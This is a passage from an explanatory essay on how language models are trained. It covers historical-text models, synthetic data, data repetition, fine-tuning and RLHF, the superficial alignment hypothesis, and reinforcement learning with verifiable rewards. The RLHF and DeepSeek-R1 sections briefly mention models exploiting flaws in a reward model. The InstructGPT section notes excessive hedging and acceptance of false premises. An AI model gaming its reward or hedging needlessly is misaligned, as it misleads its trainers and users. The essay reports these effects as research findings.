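Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM with stricter rules and less text (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly 98 percent of them from digitised books in Harvard's library. Training went through this text 2.59 times. For fine-tuning, they took answers from documents written before 1914 and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude or TypewriterLM then wrote an instruction for each answer.

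Some later text still leaked in. The team traced the model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a periodical that the library had catalogued under the year of its first issue.

The table compares the base model with talkie and two models trained on modern text. All scores are percentages, and guessing would give about 25. Luo and colleagues also removed questions on modern topics from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending. They then had Claude rewrite some of the remaining questions in nineteenth-century style, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

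| Model | Parameters | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag | HellaSwag without modern topics | Rewritten in older style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

On the original questions, TypewriterLM scores far below GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Removing questions about modern topics made almost no difference, but changing the style of the questions closed nearly the whole gap and cut Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than 2. The rewritten set has fewer than half as many questions as the filtered one, so the columns don't compare exactly the same items. Still, much of the historical models' apparent weakness in common sense seems to have been unfamiliarity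 with the way people write now.

The science scores are harder to explain by the age of the training text. TypewriterLM trails GPT-2 XL by 7.5 points on ARC-Easy, and Qwen3-4B beats talkie by more than 20. Some school science is newer than 1930, but a good part of Qwen's lead must come from training on far more text, much of it chosen with such tests in mind.

### Open licences and a child's share of words

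The Common Pile, published in 2025 by a group led by EleutherAI and the University of Toronto, is a less extreme test than dropping the web altogether. It leaves out most ordinary web pages but keeps some of the most useful material on the web. It contains about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, Wikipedia, open-source code, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

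The group trained two 7-billion-parameter models, named Comma, on one and two trillion tokens of it. They performed about as well as the first two generations of Meta's Llama at the same size and with similar compute. Comma did well on code and academic knowledge, but less well on tests of everyday common sense such as HellaSwag, perhaps because few people openly license blog posts about their hobbies. Talkie showed roughly the reverse pattern, which suggests that code and factual knowledge depend more on certain kinds of documents than on the web as a whole.

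The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well models can learn from a small amount of text. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13, and the organisers' collection leans towards transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books. The limit is equivalent to about 140 million tokens, less than a thousandth of talkie's training set. The best entries judge which of two sentences is grammatical about as well as models trained on thousands of times more text, but none of them is a general assistant. Models evidently need little text to learn grammar but a great deal to learn about the world, since they can't learn facts that aren't in their training text.

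Early entrants got more out of their small allowance of text by training on it many times, and in 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes over the text.

### Text written by other models

Developers can also have a language model write the training text, which researchers call synthetic data. Microsoft's Phi models made the idea popular. The first, from 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained to write code on about 7 billion tokens of carefully filtered web code, plus textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved about half of the HumanEval problems, more than some much larger models of the time. By Phi-4, at the end of 2024, synthetic text made up about 40 percent of the training mix.

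More recent work mostly rewrites existing pages instead of inventing new ones, as NVIDIA did when it turned web pages into questions and answers. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, trained a small model specifically for rewriting. It starts as a 1-billion-parameter chat model and produces several versions of each page. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to write versions that score well on four measures:

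- how much another language model rates the new version above the original,
- whether the meaning stays close to the original,
- whether the layout stays the same,
- whether the length grows by no more than a quarter.

Yu and Xiong compared three ways of getting training text from the same collection of web pages. In the first, they kept only the best pages and repeated them about four times. In the second, they loosened the filter to get twice as many pages and repeated those twice. In the third, they combined the best pages with an equal amount of rewritten text, also repeated about twice. Each score is an average over 22 tasks, and guessing would again give 0.

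| Model size | Best pages only | Looser filter | Best pages and rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 19.0 | 18.9 | 21.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 27.1 | 29.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | not tested | 36.7 |

Rewriting beat both alternatives. When Yu and Xiong trained the largest model for 50 percent longer, the version with rewritten text gained another 0.6 points and the version without it gained only 0.2, as one would expect if repeated pages were becoming less useful. But the relative improvement from rewriting fell from 14.5 percent for the smallest model to 3.7 percent for the largest, so rewriting may not help a model a hundred times larger by a similar amount.

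Developers who train on synthetic text still depend on the web. The rewriter worked on web pages, and most of the text used to train the rewriter and the model that judged it also came from the web. Synthetic text carries that influence into the new model indirectly, just as talkie got some of its conversational style from Claude.

Rewriting probably helps by saying the same things more clearly and in more than one way, rather than by adding knowledge. The rewriter was smaller than two of the three models it helped to train, and its training rewarded it for preserving the meaning of the text. A larger model writing the text could also transfer facts and habits of reasoning, which is closer to what happened with Phi.

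There is an exception when answers can be checked. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had written much of its synthetic data, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Its developers had generated many solutions and kept those that agreed with one another or passed tests, so the selected text was better than the generating model's average output. Phi-4 did much worse than GPT-4o on obscure facts, which comparing answers cannot supply.

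Without such checks, errors can build up. Yu and Xiong cite work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who trained a series of models on one another's output and found that the models deteriorated quickly. Rare knowledge disappears first, because it seldom appears in a model's output.

### What repeated text is worth

The simplest way to stretch a limited supply of text is to use it again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured what this achieves by training transformers with 23 million to 361 million parameters on up to 16 passes through the same text. They also trained each size on fresh text only, which let them convert any loss into the number of fresh tokens that would have produced it. The value of a repeated token is then

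η = (U′ − U) / (D − U)

U is the number of unique tokens, D is the total number of training tokens including repeats, and U′ is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss. If a model trains on a billion tokens twice and reaches the loss that 1.9 billion fresh tokens would have given, the billion repeated tokens had the same effect as 0.9 billion fresh ones, so η is 0.9.

A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. Later passes were worth less. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one by the fourth or fifth pass. With 300 tokens per parameter, the drop to half took about ten passes. This refines a result by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text. TypewriterLM trained on 19 tokens per parameter, so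 its 2.59 passes were well short of the point where repeated tokens lose half their value, if the rule holds for a model 20 times the size of any in these experiments.

Too much repetition does harm. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended up worse than after a single pass. The extra loss compared with fresh text rises almost in proportion to

z = (R − 1) × N / U

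where R is the number of passes and N the number of parameters. A model with twice as many parameters therefore pays about twice the price for re-reading the same text, presumably because it has more room to memorise it. When the text was fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

Going through the whole collection before repeating any of it also worked much better than repeating each portion several times before moving to the next.

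A developer with little text can also make the model larger. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), an experiment with Polish text from before 1919, each step up in size between 47 million and 349 million parameters lowered the loss about twice as much as a second pass did. Based on their fitted curves, Chai and Xiong recommend increasing the model size and the number of passes together when the supply of text is fixed, up to about five passes. Beyond that, the predicted loss rose however the extra compute was used.

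This gives a rough idea of what happens if good web text runs short and a developer has only FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass suits a model with 750 billion parameters and takes about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Five passes with a model five times as large would take 25 times as much compute, or 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, which is around three times what Mohri and colleagues estimated for the largest current pretraining runs. A shortage of text therefore wouldn't stop progress at once, but if compute kept growing at its past pace, it would increase 25-fold in only a few years. The estimate is rough partly because it extends a rule from small models to one about 10,000 times larger.

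The limit of five passes may depend on the training recipe, which Chai and Xiong did not vary. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, increased weight decay, which discourages memorisation, as the models and the number of passes grew. They also averaged the predictions of several snapshots saved during each run. With these changes, the loss on a fixed dataset kept falling as they added compute, whereas with older recipes it rose.

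Their headline figure is an extrapolation. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, they estimate that a model should have about 7,000 times as many parameters as the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give it. Some of the experiments behind this estimate used datasets of only 50 million tokens, and the team checked its settings at no more than 16 times the compute used to fit them. I trust the direction of the result much more than the number. It suggests that developers could keep using extra compute in place of new text for longer than the five-pass limit implies.

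### Are language models a cultural technology?

In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are cultural and social technologies. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. People tend instead to discuss the models as if they were intelligent agents in the making. On Farrell and colleagues' view, a language model summarises and reorganises what people have written, and its abilities come largely from those people.

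Much of the evidence fits the view that a model reorganises human writing. If it does, the subject of that writing should matter a great deal, and whether it was ever on the web shouldn't matter. talkie has general ability with language, is more accurate about its own period than its twin, and has almost no ability to program. The opinions in its output are also those of its sources. In an exchange in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, talkie's reply described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", and then listed possible flashpoints, including China and Japan. People wrote both things in the 1920s. Synthetic text also fits, since it mostly carries human writing from one model to the next.

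The decoding function is a small problem for the view, because Python did not exist in 1930. Farrell and colleagues could answer that applying an old pattern to new material is a kind of reorganising. That is reasonable, but the view rules out less if "reorganising" covers this too. Phi-4 is a bigger problem. When developers generate many solutions and keep the ones that pass a test, the test adds information that wasn't in anyone's writing. A model trained on those solutions can do better than the model that wrote them.

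Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained only on text up to 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If a model succeeded, it would be very hard to argue that it had merely reorganised what it had read. We would learn almost nothing from a failure by a model of talkie's size, since nearly all the physicists of 1911 would have failed too.

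## What does fine-tuning add to a pretrained model?

Fine-tuning makes a model much better at doing what people ask and costs very little compared with pretraining, but it adds few facts. Some researchers argue that it teaches little more than a style of answering, though work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it changes more than that, sometimes for the worse.

### The same prompt before and after

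Ouyang and colleagues show how GPT-3 and InstructGPT, its fine-tuned version, responded to the same prompts. Both models have 175 billion parameters. The team chose prompts that illustrate particular behaviors but didn't select among the outputs.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What is the list C for in this Python function? | Four multiple-choice options and no answer | An explanation that is roughly right |
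| Write a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece | Three more writing prompts in French | A story in French about the frog |
| What happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin? | The pumpkin pulls the ball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets | There is no way to predict this accurately, but the pumpkin may break |
| Why is it important to eat socks after meditating? | A mock-spiritual dialogue about the taste of socks | Several theories about why people need to do so |

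GPT-3's first two outputs are sensible ways to continue an exam paper and a list of writing prompts. GPT-3 answered the code question about half of the time, so it had some of this ability before fine-tuning. InstructGPT was more reliable on both non-English and code tasks, even though over 96 percent of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little was about code.

The other two rows show faults in the fine-tuned model. InstructGPT answers the question about socks as if its premise were true, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. It also hedges far too much about the pumpkin, perhaps because the team had told its contractors to reward humility.

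### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning is next-token prediction on chosen examples. Each example pairs a prompt x with a good answer y, and the loss usually counts only the tokens of the answer:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a contractor answers a question about what the list C does in a piece of code. A training step on this example makes that answer more probable after the question. Other continuations, such as a set of multiple-choice options, become less probable because the probabilities must add up to 1. After training on thousands of varied examples, the network tends to answer questions that weren't among them.

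The loss is a poor guide to when to stop fine-tuning. InstructGPT's loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but people's ratings of its answers kept rising, and OpenAI trained it for 16 passes. The loss and the ratings probably diverged because a question can have many good answers, while the loss measures only how well the model predicts the one a contractor wrote.

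### Learning from preferences

It is often easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and RLHF makes use of this. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, so each ranking provided between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

The team used these pairs to train the reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that gives an answer a single score r instead of predicting tokens. For a pair in which people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss is

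−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people prefer y₁. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31. Only the difference affects the loss, so the team shifted all the scores to give the contractors' demonstrations an average of zero.

In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm named PPO adjusts the language model to maximise the average, over its own answers to new prompts, of

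r(x, y) − β log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

Here P is the model in training, and P₀ is the supervised fine-tuned model it starts from. The second term penalizes P for drifting away from P₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the language model could exploit errors in the reward model, for instance by writing long, confident answers if the reward model overrates them.

The best possible solution has a simple form, which Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use as the basis of their method:

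P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this invented example, the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", and only three outputs are possible:

| Output | Probability at the start | Reward | Probability with β = 1 | Probability with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another quiz question | 0.70 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
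| Lyon | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A weaker penalty lets the fine-tuned model differ more from the starting model. But the formula only multiplies the starting probabilities, so an answer with zero probability in the starting model keeps zero probability.

Reinforcement learning also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this decline by mixing in ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining text. Raters liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without that text mixed in.

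### What InstructGPT gained for its cost

In the best-known result, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They judged how well each output served a customer's request, and GPT-3's output often didn't address the request at all. The small model almost certainly didn't contain more knowledge than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

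A good prompt could provide some of the benefit of fine-tuning. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions better when placed before them. With the better of their prompts, labelers preferred the large InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 71 percent of the time, down from 85 percent without it.

The kind of examples mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time, although InstructGPT had learned from only about 13,000 demonstration prompts and the later feedback. The two collections lean towards tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering.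 These two kinds of task made up about 18 percent of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent.

| Stage, at 175 billion parameters | Compute in petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

The figure for reinforcement learning is higher than the 0.3 percent that Davidson and colleagues give for fine-tuning, but it is still tiny. The table doesn't include the work of the roughly 40 contractors, which may have been the scarcer resource.

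### GPT-4's exam scores

RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, which suggests that this kind of fine-tuning teaches a model little about the world. OpenAI's 2023 technical report gives the model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams as 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after. The prompts included worked examples, which cued even the base model to answer.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-4* concludes that the model's capabilities seem to come mainly from pretraining. It adds that RLHF lowers exam scores unless developers take care to prevent this. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave with 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time, but RLHF made its calibration worse. On TruthfulQA, however, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of GPT-4's lead appeared after RLHF.

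A base model may have learned that a popular saying is false and still complete it, because people usually do. Fine-tuning can make the model favor the true answer over the familiar one without adding any information. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on InstructGPT, which made things up 21 percent of the time on tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, such as summarizing a text, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

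The exam comparison applies to RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2023, which aimed at helpful and safe answers. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions.

### ChatGPT's release as a comparison

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 to developers for over two years and InstructGPT models for most of a year. The arrival of language models therefore does not explain ChatGPT's success, which OpenAI's staff did not expect. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, but the highest guess in a betting pool on first-week users was 100,000, according to an account that Willison quotes.

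Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that people at OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, recalled not wanting to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". Jan Leike, who also worked on it, said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. He credited the difference to tuning that brought the model closer to what people wanted and to an easily accessible chat interface.

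The chat format also helped with fine-tuning. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel (2024) that contractors working on the earlier instruction-following models had found it confusing to write helpful completions for arbitrary text, but that they knew intuitively how a helpful assistant should talk. This intuition made the training data more consistent and the model's behavior more sensible.

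ChatGPT was also free. OpenAI changed the tuning, format and price together, so we can't tell from the number of users how much each change mattered. That number doesn't measure ability either, since a model can become much more popular without being able to do anything new.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (the paper's word for fine-tuning a model into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

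For "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote 200. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The whole set was about 750,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the text used in LLaMA's pretraining.

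People then compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts:

| Compared with | LIMA's answer at least as good |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude (2023) | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |

LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not improve results, but using more varied prompts and better answers did.

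None of LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples was a conversation. The model could still hold one, but in six of ten test conversations it stopped following instructions within three exchanges. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the examples and retrained it, the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. It seems unlikely that 30 dialogues could teach a network to converse from scratch, which suggests that the model learned much of this ability in pretraining.

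Prompting gives similar evidence without any training. URIAL, a method Lin and colleagues published in 2023, puts a short explanation and as few as three example answers before each question. This is enough to make a strong base model act much like an assistant. Lin and colleagues also compared base and fine-tuned models token by token. The two agreed at most positions and differed mainly in stylistic words, such as those that open an answer or introduce a warning.

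In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues tried to copy ChatGPT by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of its answers. Raters at first found the copies competitive with ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but that their factual accuracy had moved little or no closer to ChatGPT's, except on tasks that the training answers covered well. Starting from a larger base model improved the copies, while adding more of ChatGPT's answers hardly helped.

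This supports the hypothesis but weakens some of the evidence for it. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct, then LIMA's 43 percent result against GPT-4 doesn't show that the two models were close in knowledge or ability. Zhou and colleagues accept that LIMA was less robust than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often produced a weak answer.

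### Changing the scale of one stage at a time

Large chatbots usually have both a large base model and a large fine-tuned one, which makes it hard to tell what each stage contributes. Mitchell and colleagues found a way to mix sizes. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, treats fine-tuning as a set of changes to the base model's token probabilities. It measures these changes on a model of one size and applies them to a base model of another:

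P(token) ∝ P(large base) × P(small tuned) / P(small base)

One of their examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The right answer is Paris. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next token | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Beijing | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

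Fine-tuning has taught the small model to answer with a place instead of a year, but not which place is correct. The large base model favors the correct place over other places, but it tends to answer with the year. The combination answers with the correct place. If fine-tuning had taught the small model where Ma was born, the ratio for Paris would be higher than the ratio for Beijing.

Mitchell and colleagues combined base models of one size with the changes from fine-tuning models of another size, using three families: Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon. In Llama 2, they combined the 70-billion-parameter base model with the changes from fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter one, and the 7-billion-parameter base model with the changes from fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter one. GPT-4 judged the answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 factual questions. On average, a large base model with small-scale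 fine-tuning achieved nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy that came from making both large instead of small. Large-scale fine-tuning on a small base model mostly improved helpfulness.

The large base model mattered at only a few tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, only two tokens depended much on it, and one of them was part of the number of calories. This fits Lin and colleagues' observation that fine-tuning mostly affected the words around the facts.

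A larger base model also improved helpfulness somewhat, so the split isn't perfectly clean. "Large-scale fine-tuning" here means fine-tuning a bigger model, not using more examples, so the experiment doesn't show what more fine-tuning data would do. GPT-4 was also an imperfect judge of facts. It agreed with human checkers only 61 percent of the time on whether an answer contained an error, though when the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements, they found that GPT-4 was right in 77 percent of them.

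### Does fine-tuning change only the style?

Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with far more than a thousand fine-tuning examples, as Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) both observed. If the pretrained model already had the abilities and needed only to learn a format, one would expect the improvement to stop early.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, argue that LIMA and URIAL only partly support the hypothesis, because neither measures how much of the change is superficial. They defined superficial knowledge as what a model can gain from retraining only its last step, which converts the final vector into token scores. Retraining this step alone wasn't enough for good results on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so by their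 definition fine-tuning for reasoning is more than superficial.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the two sides use different definitions, and propose one that both could measure. It is based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the pretrained model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once the model is available.

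The programs can be remarkably short:

| Model and task | Score without adaptation | Score with it | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B, GSM8K | at most 29.6% | 72.2% | 545 bytes |
| OLMo 3 32B, GSM8K | at most 29.6% | 78.4% | about 150 kilobytes |
| OLMo 3 7B, English to French (BLEU, a score for translations) | 22.6 | 34.4 | 499 bytes |

These programs use the model to compress their text, so a few hundred bytes can hold more than the short paragraph they would normally hold. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes up one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes up ten. Text to which the model already gives a high probability therefore takes up almost no space, which is what the measure is meant to capture.

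Full post-training shortened the program needed for adaptation even further. Getting the team's best mathematics score from the pretrained OLMo 3 7B took a program of about 600 kilobytes. With the post-trained version, programs longer than about one kilobyte made little difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as a precise version of the idea that post-training draws out abilities the model already has.

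One of their own results fits that idea less well. The best GSM8K score they could get from the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4 percent, even with programs of several gigabytes. After post-training, the model scored 82.8 percent. They may have missed a better program, since nobody can calculate the true shortest length, and post-training had included GSM8K's training problems. Still, the result leaves room for real learning after pretraining.

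The measure also can't show what changes inside the network, because a short program can have far-reaching effects. *Represented but misread* (2026) alters parts of models at different stages of training and observes the effect on their answers. It reports that models often represent information about a text but fail to use it when they answer a question about that text, and it links a decline in the models' judgments to post-training. The change involved weights in early layers, not just the last layers or the format of the output, and it affected how the models drew information from the text when processing the question. Post-training left the representation of the text largely intact, as the hypothesis would predict.

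The effect of fine-tuning may depend more on the examples than on the method. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between making a behavior the model can already reach more likely and extending the range of behaviors it can reach. Supervised fine-tuning can do either, because very good demonstrations may teach the model something it would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model may only strengthen existing behaviors, as in the formula for RLHF. LIMA's examples were ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so they were a poor test of whether harder demonstrations can teach new skills.

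The hypothesis combines a claim about knowledge with one about capabilities. The claim about knowledge has held up well. The claim about capabilities was plausible for the chat models of 2023, but later evidence doesn't support the idea that post-training changes only the format of a model's answers.

### Can fine-tuning supply missing knowledge?

Supervised fine-tuning can in principle teach a model new facts, because it adjusts the same parameters by the same rule as pretraining. The main obstacle is the small amount of text. A set of 1,000 answers can mention only a tiny fraction of what a model learns from a trillion tokens, and it will usually state each fact once, in one wording.

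RLHF is worse suited to teaching a model new facts, because it rewards only answers that the model already produces. If a model gave a person's correct birthplace once in a million attempts, that answer would probably never appear during training to be rewarded. Even if it did, the reward model would have to score it as correct.

The experiments with historical text fit this. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 on period writing improved its choice of phrases but not its knowledge, and talkie knew almost nothing about events after 1930 even after fine-tuning on conversations with Claude. Nobody had tried to teach talkie those events, so its result shows only that a model doesn't easily pick up modern facts while learning a modern conversational style.

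*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether fine-tuning can add knowledge that was left out of pretraining. The researchers filtered a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data and found that the knowledge was hard to add back through later training. This matters for open models because anyone can fine-tune them, and a model that has only learned to refuse a question may still contain the answer. Someone with enough text on the subject could presumably restore the knowledge, but they would then be doing the missing part of the pretraining themselves.

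## Can reinforcement learning teach what pretraining did not?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model practically never solves, but apparently only by combining skills the model already learned in pretraining. On problems the base model sometimes solves, reinforcement learning mostly raises the success rate. The gains can be large. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did about as well on several mathematics and science tests as older models would have with ten times the pretraining compute.

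### One problem, four attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judgements of RLHF with a program that checks the answer. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and the model makes four attempts:

| Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, 340 + 58 | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
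| None | 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 24 | 401 | 0 | −0.58 |

The checker looks only at the final answer. The last column comes from GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, which compares each reward r with the others for the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A training step then makes the tokens of the first attempt more probable and those of the other three less probable, in proportion to their advantages. This is crude, because it also makes the correct step "17 × 25 = 425" less probable. Over thousands of problems, such errors tend to average out. Habits that are more common in right answers, such as splitting 24 into 20 and 4, become more frequent without anyone having to write solutions for the model to imitate.

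If all four attempts had failed, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally. With 16 attempts at each problem, the chance of at least one success falls quickly as problems get harder:

| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
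| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% |

An untrained network would be far below the last row, since it would produce random tokens. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) contrast language models with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch by reinforcement learning. A language model has so many possible outputs that it would almost never receive a reward without pretraining to guide it. They add that the same guidance may keep the model from finding new ways to reason, because most outputs unlike the base model's are nonsense and receive no reward.

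### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without any worked examples. The company started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model put its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

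On AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7 percent, well above the average human competitor. The answers also grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, both length and accuracy jumped, so part of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

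DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved problems impressively well but was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its training had done little to improve its writing or its answers to general questions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of conversational examples, another round of supervised fine-tuning and a second stage of reinforcement learning. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

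The AIME score can't show whether reinforcement learning taught the model anything new, since the base model already got some of the problems right. The base model may have been able to solve most of them, but only in a small fraction of attempts.

### What happens with many attempts

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, they let the model make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

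pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all wrong. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent.

Reinforcement learning can make a model solve more problems when it gets one attempt at each, but fewer when it gets a hundred. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems in any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90 percent of the time and the other four never. With a hundred attempts at each problem, the base model would probably solve all ten, while the trained model would solve only six.

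| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 60% | 60% |

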